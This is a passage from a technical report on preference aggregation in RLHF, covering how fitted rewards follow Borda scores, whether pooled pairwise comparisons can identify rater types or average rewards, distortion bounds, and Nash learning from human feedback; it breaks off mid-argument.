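A response's reward for a randomly chosen rater is its average reward plus a deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average rewards if the deviations are independent across responses, all have the same distribution, and can differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Suppose response a has a higher average than response b. Since their deviations have the same distribution, a beats any third response at least as often as b does, and a beats b more than half the time. So a has the higher Borda score.

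Thurstone's independent normal errors meet these conditions if they all have the same spread. Such noise is therefore harmless to the order, but disagreement between rater types usually isn't, because it tends to concentrate on particular responses. In the example, raters differ by 10 units on a, by 2 on b and not at all on c. Independence is doubtful too, because a rater who likes one long answer will probably like the next one.

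For each of the three pairs, the majority chooses the response with the higher average reward, so the failure does not come from a majority outvoting a minority with stronger preferences. The fit still ranks b above a, because b beats c by a much larger margin than a does.

### How a third response can decide the order

Only a tenth of the raters in the example put c first, and it has the lowest average reward. Yet c's share of the sampled responses determines which of the other two gets the higher fitted reward. Against either a or b as the opponent, a's win rate is 10 points higher than b's (counting a response against its own copy as 50%). Against c, it is 30 points lower. The Borda score of a therefore exceeds that of b by

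0.1·(1 − D(c)) − 0.3·D(c) = 0.1 − 0.4·D(c).

If c makes up 20% of the responses, a comes first, and if it makes up 30%, b does.

Shirali and colleagues give a more delicate example, with two equally common rater types who choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Type A has rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses, and type B has rewards of 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses are equally common in the dataset. When the third response's share rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the fitted reward for the first response overtakes that for the second, although the second has the higher average reward (5 against 4.5). This small change is enough because the first two are almost tied, with the second winning 50.2% of their comparisons. The ranking also depends on how noisy the choices are. When all three responses are equally common, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 puts the second response back above the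 first.

Unlimited data would not remove this sensitivity, because it comes from the definition of the Borda score. Dumoulin and colleagues describe drawing both responses independently from the pretrained model as a common choice in RLHF, and this satisfies the theorem's sampling assumption. A response's Borda score is then its chance of being preferred to another output sampled from that model. If the developer later collects comparisons with outputs of a newer model, the fitted reward can rank responses differently even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

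Leaving out a pair can have an even larger effect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this dependence on the dataset with a Condorcet cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each in two thirds of comparisons. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If nobody compares c with a, the fit puts a first and predicts that a would beat c 80% of the time, when a would actually win 33%. Leaving out the first pair instead puts b first, and leaving out the second puts c first.

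With win rates for every pair, an analyst can check whether the order of two responses depends on how common each response is. It does not if one of the two has at least as high a win rate as the other against every response in the set. This condition always holds when a single reward governs the choices, because the response with the higher reward then has the higher win rate against any response.

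### Political surveys as a test

To measure how often the problem arises with real disagreement, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They grouped respondents by party leaning and treated each group as a rater type. Respondents did not compare pairs of answers, so the researchers inferred each group's reward for an answer from the share of the group that gave it. For this they assumed the choice model that extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. They then calculated the win rates. They left out questions with only two answers, where the shares cannot affect the order.

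On 306 questions (20%), changing how common each answer is could alter the Borda ranking that holds when all answers are equally common. On 136 of these questions, the top answer could change. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the total share from some answers to others (a total variation distance below 0.23) was enough to alter the ranking.

Shirali and colleagues call this a modest change, but with four answers at 25% each, a distance of 0.23 could mean almost removing one. They also searched for the smallest change that would alter the ranking, so a typical change of that size would often leave it intact. However, datasets of sampled responses are rarely close to uniform, and nobody designs them to keep the ranking stable.

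On one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal group shares, the Borda score ranked the third of four answers first, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, which was the first preference of Republicans. Changing the shares by a distance of 0.2 changed the Borda winner. The researchers picked this question as an illustration, and they report that the two rankings agreed on most questions, perhaps because the groups often answered alike. It is also odd to rank answers for a whole population when each answer is about the respondent's own car. The surveys are therefore better evidence that real disagreement can produce these reversals than of how often it does so in preference data for chatbots.

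### The case for Borda

A developer might deliberately choose Borda's rule because, unlike the average reward, it doesn't need a common unit of reward across raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as favoring responses that many people find acceptable over those that some people support deeply. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly associates it with consensus candidates. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving little weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

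They also prove that anonymous comparisons rule out most rules that award points for each position in a rater's ranking and add them up. Unless each step up the ranking is worth the same number of points, as in Borda's rule, two populations with identical win rates can have different results. Anonymous pairwise labels therefore can't determine how many raters rank each option first, which is what most elections count.

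An example from Shirali and colleagues shows what a preference for consensus means in practice. Three equally common types of rater judge short, medium and long summaries:

| Rater type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the highest Borda score, although no type strongly favors it and it has the lowest average reward. With Bradley–Terry noise it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, but if the raters chose without noise it would win two thirds. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion." Someone who has to write one summary for everybody might call the medium summary a fair compromise, especially if they doubt that a 4 from type A means the same as a 4 from type B.

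Borda's rule has well-known faults. It can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one in more than half of their comparisons. In the three-response population at the start, a is the Condorcet winner but b has the highest Borda score. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If slightly more than a sixth of those who put a first and b second pretended to prefer c to b, b's win rate over c would drop below 80% and its average win rate below 60%, and a would come first.

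The defense also relies on an analogy with elections, where the list of candidates is fixed and each voter ranks all of them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that RLHF has no such list, because the possible outputs are practically endless and the model changes as data are collected. Borda's rule may treat the raters fairly for a given set of responses, but it doesn't determine which responses belong in the set or how common each should be.

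### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer a different defense in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails basic requirements for a voting rule, and answer that developers rarely pay for more than one label per pair. For example, OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which provides one label for each pair of responses.

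When every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, each pair's recorded win rate is either 0 or 1, and the Borda score amounts to a count of wins. A response that has won all its comparisons has the highest possible count, so the fit ranks it first. The fit also recovers the whole ranking if the labels are consistent with one. Xiao and colleagues prove both results under this assumption. If the labels form a cycle of three, the fitted rewards are equal.

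This keeps the fit faithful to the recorded labels, but the "majority" in the theorem is a single label. Suppose each of the three pairs in the earlier population gets one label from a different random rater. Response a then wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, response b with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and response c with probability 0.04. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. So the fit is no more likely to pick response a, which has majority support, than response b. If a single rater labels all three pairs, the fit returns that rater's ranking, which puts response a first 60% of the time.

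A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If the same three kinds of response appear under thousands of similar prompts, and the network scores each kind alike across those prompts, the single labels average out to the original win rates. On average b wins 1.3 comparisons per prompt and a wins 1.2, so the network ranks b first, as Borda's rule does. The guarantee therefore applies only when the model fits each prompt separately, which reward models don't do.

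Xiao and colleagues call the favorable property of current practice largely incidental and suggest a way to secure it when each pair has several labels. The developer takes a majority vote on each pair and trains on the results, using each pair once. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, which is Copeland's rule. In the example, a beats two responses, b beats one and c beats none, so a comes first. The number of times raters compared each pair no longer affects the ranking, as long as every pair has enough labels to establish its majority.

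Sometimes there is no majority winner. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three labelers, a cycle among the responses becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls reward-based alignment statistically fragile for a similar reason. But a cycle among poor responses does no harm if another response beats them all.

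*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) generalizes the idea by matching different training losses to different voting rules, so a developer can choose the rule openly instead of inheriting Borda's. This choice can ensure that a majority winner ranks first where one exists, but it can't recover the average reward from anonymous labels. When there are only two responses, Borda's and Copeland's rules both pick the response that the majority prefers, so the college-admissions chatbot would still leave out the Pell Grant.

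## Recovering the rater types from pooled pairwise data

A developer whose raters disagree could fit several rewards, one for each rater type, and estimate each type's share of the population. The developer could then give different groups different answers, or decide openly how to weigh the groups. This works only if the pooled win rates determine the types, which depends on how many options the raters compare, how many types there are, and what the analyst assumes about the rewards.

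### Populations of fixed rankings

Suppose first that raters choose without noise, so that a type is a ranking. In one population, half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Each population pairs a ranking with its reverse, so every win rate is 50% in both. Yet half of the second population likes B best, and nobody in the first does.

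Unequal shares make the problem easier. If the analyst knows that there are exactly two types, with shares of 70% and 30%, every win rate is 100%, 70%, 30% or 0%, and the analyst can tell from each one which response each type prefers. Win rates of 70% for A over B, B over C and A over C would mean that the larger type ranks the responses A, B, C and the smaller type ranks them in reverse.

That conclusion depends on knowing the number of types. A population with three types, of which 40% rank the responses A, B, C, 30% B, A, C and 30% C, A, B, produces the same three win rates. Here 30% of raters like B best, compared with none in the two-type population. If any of the six rankings may occur, there are five free shares and only three win rates to determine them. For five responses, there are 119 free shares and ten win rates.

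### Counting the unknowns

Noisy choices carry more information, because win rates then depend on the sizes of the reward differences. If each type follows the Bradley–Terry model, its rewards for n options contain n − 1 free numbers apart from the arbitrary constant. K types therefore have K(n − 1) free rewards and K − 1 free shares, for a total of Kn − 1 unknowns. The data provide one win rate for each pair, or n(n − 1)/2 in all.

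| Options | Win rates | Unknowns with two types | Unknowns with three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

When the unknowns outnumber the win rates, recovery fails for almost every population. With two types and four options, for example, the analyst can usually change all seven unknowns slightly together without changing the six win rates. K types therefore need at least 2K + 1 options, which means five for two types and seven for three.

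Having at least as many win rates as unknowns doesn't guarantee that the rater types can be uniquely identified. The equation x² = 4 has one unknown but two solutions. Similarly, two quite different pairs of rater types might both satisfy the ten equations that five options provide.

### Two types and five options

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that, with two Bradley–Terry types and five or more options, pooled pairwise data generically identify (that is, for almost all parameter values) both types' rewards and their shares, apart from which type is called type 1. Earlier proofs needed richer data, such as several comparisons known to come from the same type, or choices among three options.

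The proof replaces each reward r with the weight e^r. Let option i have weight xᵢ for type 1 and yᵢ for type 2, and let p be the share of type 1. Each pair of options then gives an equation:

p·xᵢ/(xᵢ + xⱼ) + (1 − p)·yᵢ/(yᵢ + yⱼ) = win rate of i over j.

Multiplying by the denominators turns these into polynomial equations, and setting the first option's weight to 1 for both types removes the arbitrary constants.

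1. The equations have at least two solutions for almost every population: the true one, and the same one with the types' names swapped.
2. If complex numbers are allowed, a system of polynomial equations like this one has the same number of solutions at almost all parameter values. Counting the solutions for one typical population is therefore enough.
3. The test population must not be an untypical one. The equation (1 − tx)x = 0 shows the danger. It has two solutions, 0 and 1/t, for every t except 0, where the second has moved off to infinity. Someone who tested only t = 0 would count one solution and wrongly conclude that there is usually one. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues rewrite the system as a Gröbner basis, an equivalent set of polynomials, and check that none of its coefficients vanishes at the test population.
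4. In their test population, 30% of raters give the five options weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 70% give them weights of 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2. A computer algebra program confirmed that the coefficients don't vanish there and that the system has exactly two solutions.
5. A sixth option adds two unknown weights and five win rates. Once the first five options are solved, the new equations are linear in the two weights and their product, and they almost always have a single solution. The same step works for a seventh option and so on.

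When the share of each rater type is known in advance, the researchers work out the case of a 70/30 split. They again assume at least five options, although counting equations and unknowns alone would allow four. They leave open what happens with more than two types and whether a practical number of labels would be enough to find the solution.

The theorem assumes that there are two types and that each follows the Bradley–Terry model. With five options, there is only one more win rate than there are unknowns, so the data allow a single check on those assumptions, while six options allow four checks.

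### Where recovery fails

One exception in the paper involves two populations of raters, who all give a reward of 0 to every option except options 1 and 2. In the first population, half the raters give both of these options c and the other half give both −c. In the second, half give c to option 1 and −c to option 2, and the other half do the reverse. Every win rate is 50% in both populations, even though everyone in the first is indifferent between options 1 and 2 and everyone in the second prefers one of them.

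This is another case of equal camps with opposite rewards, which make any set of options look tied. Such populations are rare in the technical sense that one drawn at random would almost surely not be of this kind. Describing two types over five options generally takes nine numbers, but only four if the shares must be equal and the rewards opposite. Real populations aren't drawn at random, however, and opinion on a contested subject may well be close to an even split between opposites. When it is close but not exact, the types can be recovered in principle, but this takes a great many labels.

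Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove a theorem that seems to contradict the positive result. Applied to pairwise comparisons, it implies that no mixture model with a fixed number of types is identifiable if that number is two or more. In their counterexamples, raters of every type are indifferent among all options but one. For example, suppose half the raters choose option 1 over any other option with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.4. In a second population, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. Option 1 wins 60% of its comparisons in both populations, and every other pair splits evenly. However many options there are, the 60% is the only informative win rate, and it can't determine both types' rewards for option 1 and the share of raters in each type.

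The two theorems are compatible because Zhao and Xia require strict identifiability, meaning that recovery must work at every parameter value, so a single exception refutes it. A population with two types and five options generally takes nine numbers to describe, but their exceptional populations take only three, so they also have measure zero.

The generic result is more useful to a developer, who has one population and wants to know whether its types can be recovered. But the counterexample is a reason to check whether that population is an exception. For example, if five answers to a question are the same except that one mentions religion, raters may well disagree about that one and have no preference among the other four.

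### One win rate for each prompt

Typical language-model data are much further from these conditions. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers, as having 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so each response appears in only one comparison. If each type can have any rewards on any prompt, every prompt adds two unknown reward differences but only one win rate. With M prompts, there are 2M + 1 unknowns and M win rates, so the shortage grows as more prompts are collected.

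More responses per prompt would help, but four are not enough. With four responses to each of M prompts, there are 6M + 1 unknowns but only 6M win rates, one too few for any M. UltraFeedback, another public dataset, has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts.

Five responses per prompt would generically identify the two types on each prompt, but the analyst would also have to match the types across prompts. The types' labels are arbitrary, an ambiguity statisticians call label switching. This is harmless when all the options belong to one set, but it can matter a great deal when there are many separate sets. If the shares are 70% and 30%, the analyst can match the larger groups across prompts. If the shares are equal, anonymous comparisons can't show whether the people who want short answers about cooking are the same people who want blunt answers about tax. There are then 2^(M−1) ways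 to join the groups across M prompts, and all of them fit the data equally well.

Leaderboard data look better by this count because the options are the language models. Fang and colleagues list a Chatbot Arena dataset with 53 models, which gives 1,378 possible pairs for estimating the 105 unknowns of a two-type mixture. But the two types may not be types of rater, since a mixture of prompts can produce the same pattern as a mixture of people.

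### What shared features add

To learn from many prompts at once, the analyst has to assume that the prompts have something in common. The simplest assumption is that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length, accuracy and politeness, and that a rater's weights, or tastes, are the same on every prompt. With two types and ten features, the unknowns are ten weights for each type and the share of raters who belong to the first type. That makes 21 unknowns regardless of the number of prompts, and every pair with a new combination of feature differences adds an equation.

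Suppose length is the only feature that matters. Seventy percent of raters like it, with a taste of 2 for every extra hundred words, and 30% dislike it, with a taste of −1. Here is how often the longer response wins, compared with a population in which everyone has a taste of 0.834:

| Extra words | Two types | One type |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.5% | 60.3% |
| 100 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| 200 | 72.3% | 84.1% |
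| 400 | 70.5% | 96.6% |

If every pair differed by 100 words, the two populations would be indistinguishable. Larger differences separate them clearly, because the win rate of the longer response approaches 100% with one rater type but levels off at 70%, the share of raters who like length, with two. Variation in a feature can thus distinguish the populations, as additional options did before. It also helps when labels are scarce, because researchers can pool pairs from different prompts with similar feature differences to estimate a win rate.

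The assumption is strong. The features must include everything that matters to raters, their effects must be linear, and tastes must stay the same from prompt to prompt. Suppose instead that there is only one type of rater, who prefers long answers on tax prompts (70% of the total) and short answers on cooking prompts (the other 30%). If the analyst leaves out the topic, the data will exactly match the two-type column of the table. The analyst would then report two types of rater, when the difference is actually between topics.

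### Raters with opposite tastes

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study this linear model without fixing the number of types, so tastes can have any distribution. They prove that two-way choices don't identify the distribution if each rater makes only one comparison, even with infinitely many raters. Their proof uses the familiar exception of two equal-sized groups with opposite tastes, β and −β, whose choices average to a 50% win rate whatever β is.

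The same cancellation makes many more populations unidentifiable once the number of types is unknown. Suppose 60% of raters have a taste for length of 2, and the other 40% are indifferent to it. The indifferent raters choose the longer response half the time, which adds 20 percentage points to its win rate. If we replace them with two groups of 20% each, one with a taste of 3 and the other with a taste of −3, these groups also add exactly 20 points at every difference in length. So no amount of variation in length can determine whether those 40% are indifferent or evenly split between opposite tastes.

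An experiment in the paper includes such a pair. The researchers simulated users with three personalities, each represented by weights on five traits. Two were exact opposites, with 30% of users each, and the other 40% of users had the third. Each user chose once between phrases such as "act wild and crazy." The researchers then trained a set of language models to match the hidden types and scored each type by its best-matching model. With two-way choices, these models agreed with the opposite personalities in 51.5% and 55.0% of cases, and with the third in 65.1%. Models trained on a large dataset with known types agreed in 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0% of cases.

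The method learned little or nothing about the opposite pair, since guessing would give about 50% and choosing the best of several models can push the result slightly higher. This matches the theory, because the pair adds 30 percentage points to every win rate regardless of its tastes. Choices among three phrases raised both figures to 58.4%.

The positive and negative theorems make different assumptions:

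| Result | Number of types | Rewards | Kind of identifiability | Are two-way choices enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed at two | Free, with five or more options | Generic | Yes, apart from the types' names |
| Zhao and Xia | Fixed at any number from two up | Free, with any number of options | Strict | No |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Not fixed; tastes can have any distribution | Linear in known features | Strict | No |

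Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that two-way comparisons are insufficient for learning diverse preferences, however large the dataset. This is true if the analyst places no restrictions on the distribution of tastes. Economists had already found restrictions under which two-way comparisons are sufficient.

### Conditions under which two-way choices are enough

Economists face the same problem when they observe whether each consumer buys a product but not how much each one cares about its price or quality. They use random-coefficient models, in which these tastes vary from person to person.

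Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, split the distribution of tastes into an even part, which is the same for any taste and its opposite, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. The even part contributes 50% to the win rate whatever its shape, so the choices can reveal only the odd part. The data therefore determine how many more raters hold a taste than hold its opposite, but not how many hold each.

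That excess is enough if no two groups have exactly opposite tastes, because each group's excess then equals its size. In the example where 60% of raters like length and 40% are indifferent or divided, the excesses add up to only 60%. With enough variation in length, an analyst could therefore learn that 60% of raters have a taste of 2 and the other 40% are indifferent or split evenly between opposite tastes.

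Ichimura and Thompson (1993), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients*, give conditions that exclude opposite tastes and identify the whole distribution:

- Everyone's taste for one feature has the same known sign. For consumers this could be price, since nearly everyone prefers to pay less. For chatbot answers it might be accuracy.
- Tastes are independent of the features of the responses a rater sees, so raters don't get comparisons that suit their tastes.
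- The features can differ by any amount and in any combination.

Suppose accuracy is the feature that everyone likes, and response a is longer but less polite than b. The analyst holds those two differences fixed and looks at pairs in which a is more and more accurate. Each rater switches to a at some point, and the share who have switched by each point gives the distribution of the accuracy needed to outweigh the other differences. Repeating this for every combination of length and politeness differences gives the distribution of every weighted sum of the tastes for length and politeness, measured relative to the taste for accuracy. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, these distributions determine the joint distribution of those relative tastes.

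The version published in 1998 has a weaker first condition. All tastes must lie in some half of the space of possible tastes, but the analyst doesn't need to know which half. This means that every rater likes some particular combination of features, the same one for all of them. Gautier and Kitamura point out that analysts can use the data to test this condition, which is unusual for an assumption about hidden tastes.

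The third condition is the hardest to meet. It excludes features that take only a few values, such as whether a response is a refusal, and features with a limited range. It also excludes features calculated from others, such as length multiplied by politeness. It also requires pairs in which one response is so much more accurate that even the raters who care least about accuracy choose it, despite any other faults.

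Without a condition like the first, recovery can also fail for populations that are not rare. Ichimura and Thompson prove that if raters' tastes cover every direction, and none too sparsely, other taste distributions always fit the data equally well. Normally distributed tastes are one example, so an analyst who assumes normality gets a definite answer partly because of that assumption.

They also show that correlations between tastes are not identified, even if the analyst fixes the variance of one taste. Since the unit of reward is arbitrary, the analyst could multiply the tastes and noise of each group of raters by a different positive number. By choosing these numbers, the analyst can produce any pattern of correlations without changing any win rate. A reported correlation between liking length and liking politeness therefore depends on how the analyst fixed the scale.

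Ichimura and Thompson leave the form of the noise open. Assuming logistic noise, as the Bradley–Terry model does, fixes each rater's scale and greatly reduces the variation that the features need. Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, use only small feature differences around zero. For a single feature, let z be the difference between the two responses and β a rater's taste, and write E for the average over raters. The win rate is then

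1/2 + E[β]·z/4 − E[β³]·z³/48 + …

where all the later terms also have odd powers. The shape of the win-rate curve near zero thus reveals the average taste, the average cubed taste and so on. It never reveals the average squared taste, which measures how widely tastes are spread. This is the missing even part again.

Bajari and colleagues recover the even moments from two-way choices by assuming that a rater's tastes for different features are statistically independent. The data determine the average of β₁β₂² because it is an odd moment, with powers that add up to three. Under independence, this average equals E[β₁]·E[β₂²], so dividing it by E[β₁] gives the even moment E[β₂²].

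This division works only if E[β₁] isn't zero. If every taste is distributed symmetrically around zero, all win rates are 50% and independence doesn't help. Independence is doubtful for chatbot answers, where raters who like length probably like detail too. The theorem also requires that the averages of high powers don't grow too fast (Carleman's condition), which holds for normal distributions. Choices among three or more options don't need the independence assumption, because they lack the symmetry that hides the even powers.

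The odd-part argument and the logistic model can be combined to handle a finite number of rater types. If the features vary freely, even within a small range, two-way choices determine every type's tastes and share, as long as no type is completely indifferent and no two types have exactly opposite tastes. The analyst doesn't need to know the number of types in advance. This result is more encouraging than one would expect from counting unknowns, but it requires the right features and logistic noise for every type.

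Even when these conditions hold, learning the distribution from a finite number of labels is difficult. Gautier and Kitamura call the problem ill-posed, meaning that tiny errors in the win rates can produce large errors in the estimated distribution. Suppose half the raters have a taste of 1.5 for length and the other half have 2.5. If everyone had a taste of 1.9 instead, the win rate would change by at most about 0.7 percentage points at any difference in length. Separating the mixed population from the uniform one by two standard errors would take roughly 16,000 labels, even if every pair differed by about 50 words, the most revealing difference.

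## Recovering the population's average reward

A developer who has to give every user the same answer may not need to know the rater types. If the aim is to maximize total satisfaction, it is enough to know which response has the highest average reward. But anonymous comparisons generally don't determine even the order of the average rewards, although there is only one per response to recover, rather than one for each type.

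### What a win rate averages

Here d is a rater's reward difference between a and b, σ is the logistic function, and E is the average over raters. The win rate is E[σ(d)], and the developer wants E[d]. If σ were a straight line, each would determine the other. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) recall a voting model in which the relationship is linear. Each person votes for a single option, with a probability equal to that option's utility for them. An option's share of the votes then estimates its average utility, however much the voters differ.

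The logistic curve flattens out, so strong preferences count for less than their size. Suppose half the raters prefer a by 2 and the other half are indifferent. The average difference is 1, and a wins 69% of comparisons. If all raters agreed, a difference of 0.80 would produce the same win rate. Shirali and colleagues use the approximation

win rate ≈ σ(m) + σ″(m)·v / 2,

where m is the average reward difference, v is its variance across raters, and σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function, which is negative when m is positive. Disagreement therefore pulls the win rate toward 50%, and one win rate can't separate m from v. They also prove that no estimator that minimizes a total loss over anonymous comparisons, as most practical methods do, can estimate v consistently.

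### Two impossibility theorems

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove their theorem with two responses, a and b, and raters who choose without noise. Response a has a reward of 0 for everyone. In one population, half the raters give b a reward of 3 and the other half give it −1. In another, half give it 1 and the other half −3. Response b wins half its comparisons in both populations, but its average reward is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. A procedure that always returns the same answer for the same data must therefore be wrong about one of the two populations.

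This proof leaves two ways out. A randomized procedure might do better than guessing, and noisy choices might help because they carry information about strength of preference. Shirali and colleagues close off both. Their theorem covers any continuous link function and considers procedures whose required number of labels depends only on the average rewards. No such procedure can beat chance by a fixed margin in every population, even if there are only two rater types. The proof dilutes a few raters with strong preferences in a crowd of indifferent ones:

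1. Suppose there is a procedure that returns the right order of k responses with probability at least 1/k! + ε in every population. (There are k! possible orders, so guessing succeeds with probability 1/k!.)
2. Pick any order and any average rewards that follow it. Let a fraction 1/γ of the raters have γ times these rewards, and let everyone else give every response 0. The average rewards are the same for every γ, so the procedure needs the same number of labels, N, for every γ. If N differs between orders, use the largest.
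3. Indifferent raters choose each response half the time, so every win rate is within 1/(2γ) of 50%. The probability of any result from N labels therefore differs by at most N/(2γ) from its probability under N coin flips, and this gap vanishes as γ grows.
4. So the procedure must return the chosen order with probability at least 1/k! + ε even when its data are coin flips.
5. Coin flips are the same whichever order was chosen. The procedure would have to return each of the k! orders with at least this probability, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

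Suppose every rater prefers response a to response b by 0.2 units of reward. Then a wins 55% of comparisons, and it takes about 400 labels to distinguish that rate from an even split by two standard errors. If 1% of raters prefer a by 20 and the rest are indifferent, the average is still 0.2, but the same test takes 40,000 labels. If only one rater in 10,000 prefers a, by 2,000, the test takes 400 million.

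The theorem is compatible with the result that pooled win rates generically identify two Bradley–Terry types when there are at least five options. When the types are identified, exact win rates also determine the average rewards. But no number of labels fixed in advance is enough for all such populations, and identification fails for some of them.

### When the comparisons do settle the order

The dilution argument needs raters with arbitrarily strong preferences. If there is a known limit on how strongly anyone prefers one response to the other, in units of the raters' noise, a large enough win rate guarantees a higher average reward under logistic noise:

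| No rater prefers either response by more than | Win rate that guarantees a higher average |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 50.5% |
| 2 | about 52.7% |
| 5 | about 63.3% |
| 10 | about 73.9% |

The hardest case for each limit combines a minority whose preference is as strong as the limit allows with a majority that mildly prefers the other response. For a limit of 5, suppose 26% of raters prefer b by 5 and 74% prefer a by 1.76. The two responses have equal average rewards, although a wins 63.3% of comparisons. The two populations at the start of this report share a 60% win rate, which is below that threshold, so it doesn't determine which response has the higher average reward.

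If disagreement is symmetric, with reward differences spread evenly on both sides of their average, as in a normal distribution, the response with the higher average reward wins more than half the comparisons. A majority vote on each pair therefore gives the right order. A reward fitted to the pooled labels may still order the responses incorrectly, because it follows the Borda score instead of the majority on each pair. If disagreement is asymmetric, as in the college-admissions example, the majority vote can also be wrong.

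Shared features offer another way to recover the average. When rewards are weighted sums of known features and choices have logistic noise, the slope of the win-rate curve at zero feature difference is a quarter of the average taste, as the expansion used by Bajari and colleagues shows. This slope gives the average reward differences without requiring knowledge of the types. Groups with exactly opposite tastes make the types unrecoverable, but the average can still be recovered because these groups cancel in it as well.

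In the earlier example of raters who like or dislike length, the average taste is 1.1. When two responses differ by ten words, the longer one wins 52.7% of comparisons, which implies an average taste of about 1.1. Fitting a single rater type to pairs that differ by a hundred words gives only 0.83. But small differences require many labels. With ten-word differences, estimating the average taste to a standard error of 10% takes about 33,000. The differences must also be small enough for the raters with the strongest tastes. If 1% of raters had a taste of 100, they would add 1 to the average, but the estimate from ten-word pairs would rise by only about 0.2.

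An ordinary fit can also come close to the average reward, though without any guarantee. Shirali and colleagues relabeled a public preference dataset with three simulated rater types, who preferred long, short and medium texts. A reward model trained on the anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on, which requires knowing the types, raised agreement to 93.9%. Most of the errors in this population apparently did not come from mixing the types.

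### How much average reward can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure how much reward can be lost by not knowing the average rewards. Each rater's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a rater chooses a over b with probability σ(β·(reward of a − reward of b)), where β is the inverse temperature and a higher β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the highest average reward that any policy could achieve divided by the average reward that the method's policy achieves. It is calculated for the worst possible population, assuming unlimited labels. The best possible distortion is 1, and a method with a distortion of 2 may get only half of the achievable average reward.

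When each rater gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for large numbers of responses. With β = 5, a rater picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and the bound is

2.5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933 = 2.53.

The proof uses a population that makes every win rate 50%. For β = 5, suppose 2.47% of raters give one special response a reward of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 97.53% give the special response 0 and all others 0.01. The minority chooses the special response over another 99.3% of the time, and the majority does so 48.75% of the time, which averages to 50%. Everyone is indifferent between any two of the other responses. The special response has an average reward of 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for the rest, a ratio of 2.53. But the data don't distinguish it from the others, so a method choosing among a hundred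 responses picks it one time in a hundred.

If each rater gives several labels, a method could use the correlations between a rater's labels to find the special response. The bound still applies to any method that, when one response loses to every other, chooses that response with no more probability than a random pick would.

The bound is 1.08 for β = 1 and 5.00 for β = 10. It grows without limit as raters become more consistent, because their choices then reveal only the order of the rewards. Noise brings the logistic curve closer to a straight line over the range of rewards, though noisier choices also take more labels to measure.

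A ratio depends on where zero is, which comparisons can't determine. Adding 0.5 to all the rewards in this example would reduce the ratio from 2.53 to 1.03. The loss is only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, because nearly everyone gives every response a reward near 0. But similar populations have much larger losses. If 42% of raters give the special response 1 and the others 0, and 58% give it 0 and the others 0.35, every win rate is again about 50%. The averages are then 0.42 and 0.20, so choosing the wrong response lowers the average reward by more than a fifth of the scale.

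### Why Nash learning has a better guarantee

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons, instead of fitting a reward. If one response beats every other, the policy always produces that response. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a by equal margins, it produces each a third of the time. Such a policy always exists because two players choosing policies against each other are in a symmetric game, where neither can have an advantage.

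Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion equals the lower bound, so no method has a better worst-case guarantee from one label per rater. For β = 5, the proof rests on an inequality for any two rewards u and v between 0 and 1:

σ(5(u − v)) − 0.5 ≤ 1.25u − 0.493v.

The number 1.25 is the slope of the curve at zero, where it is steepest. The number 0.493 is its average slope from zero to the largest possible difference. Averaged over raters, the inequality limits how often one policy can beat another, given their average rewards. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average reward, so

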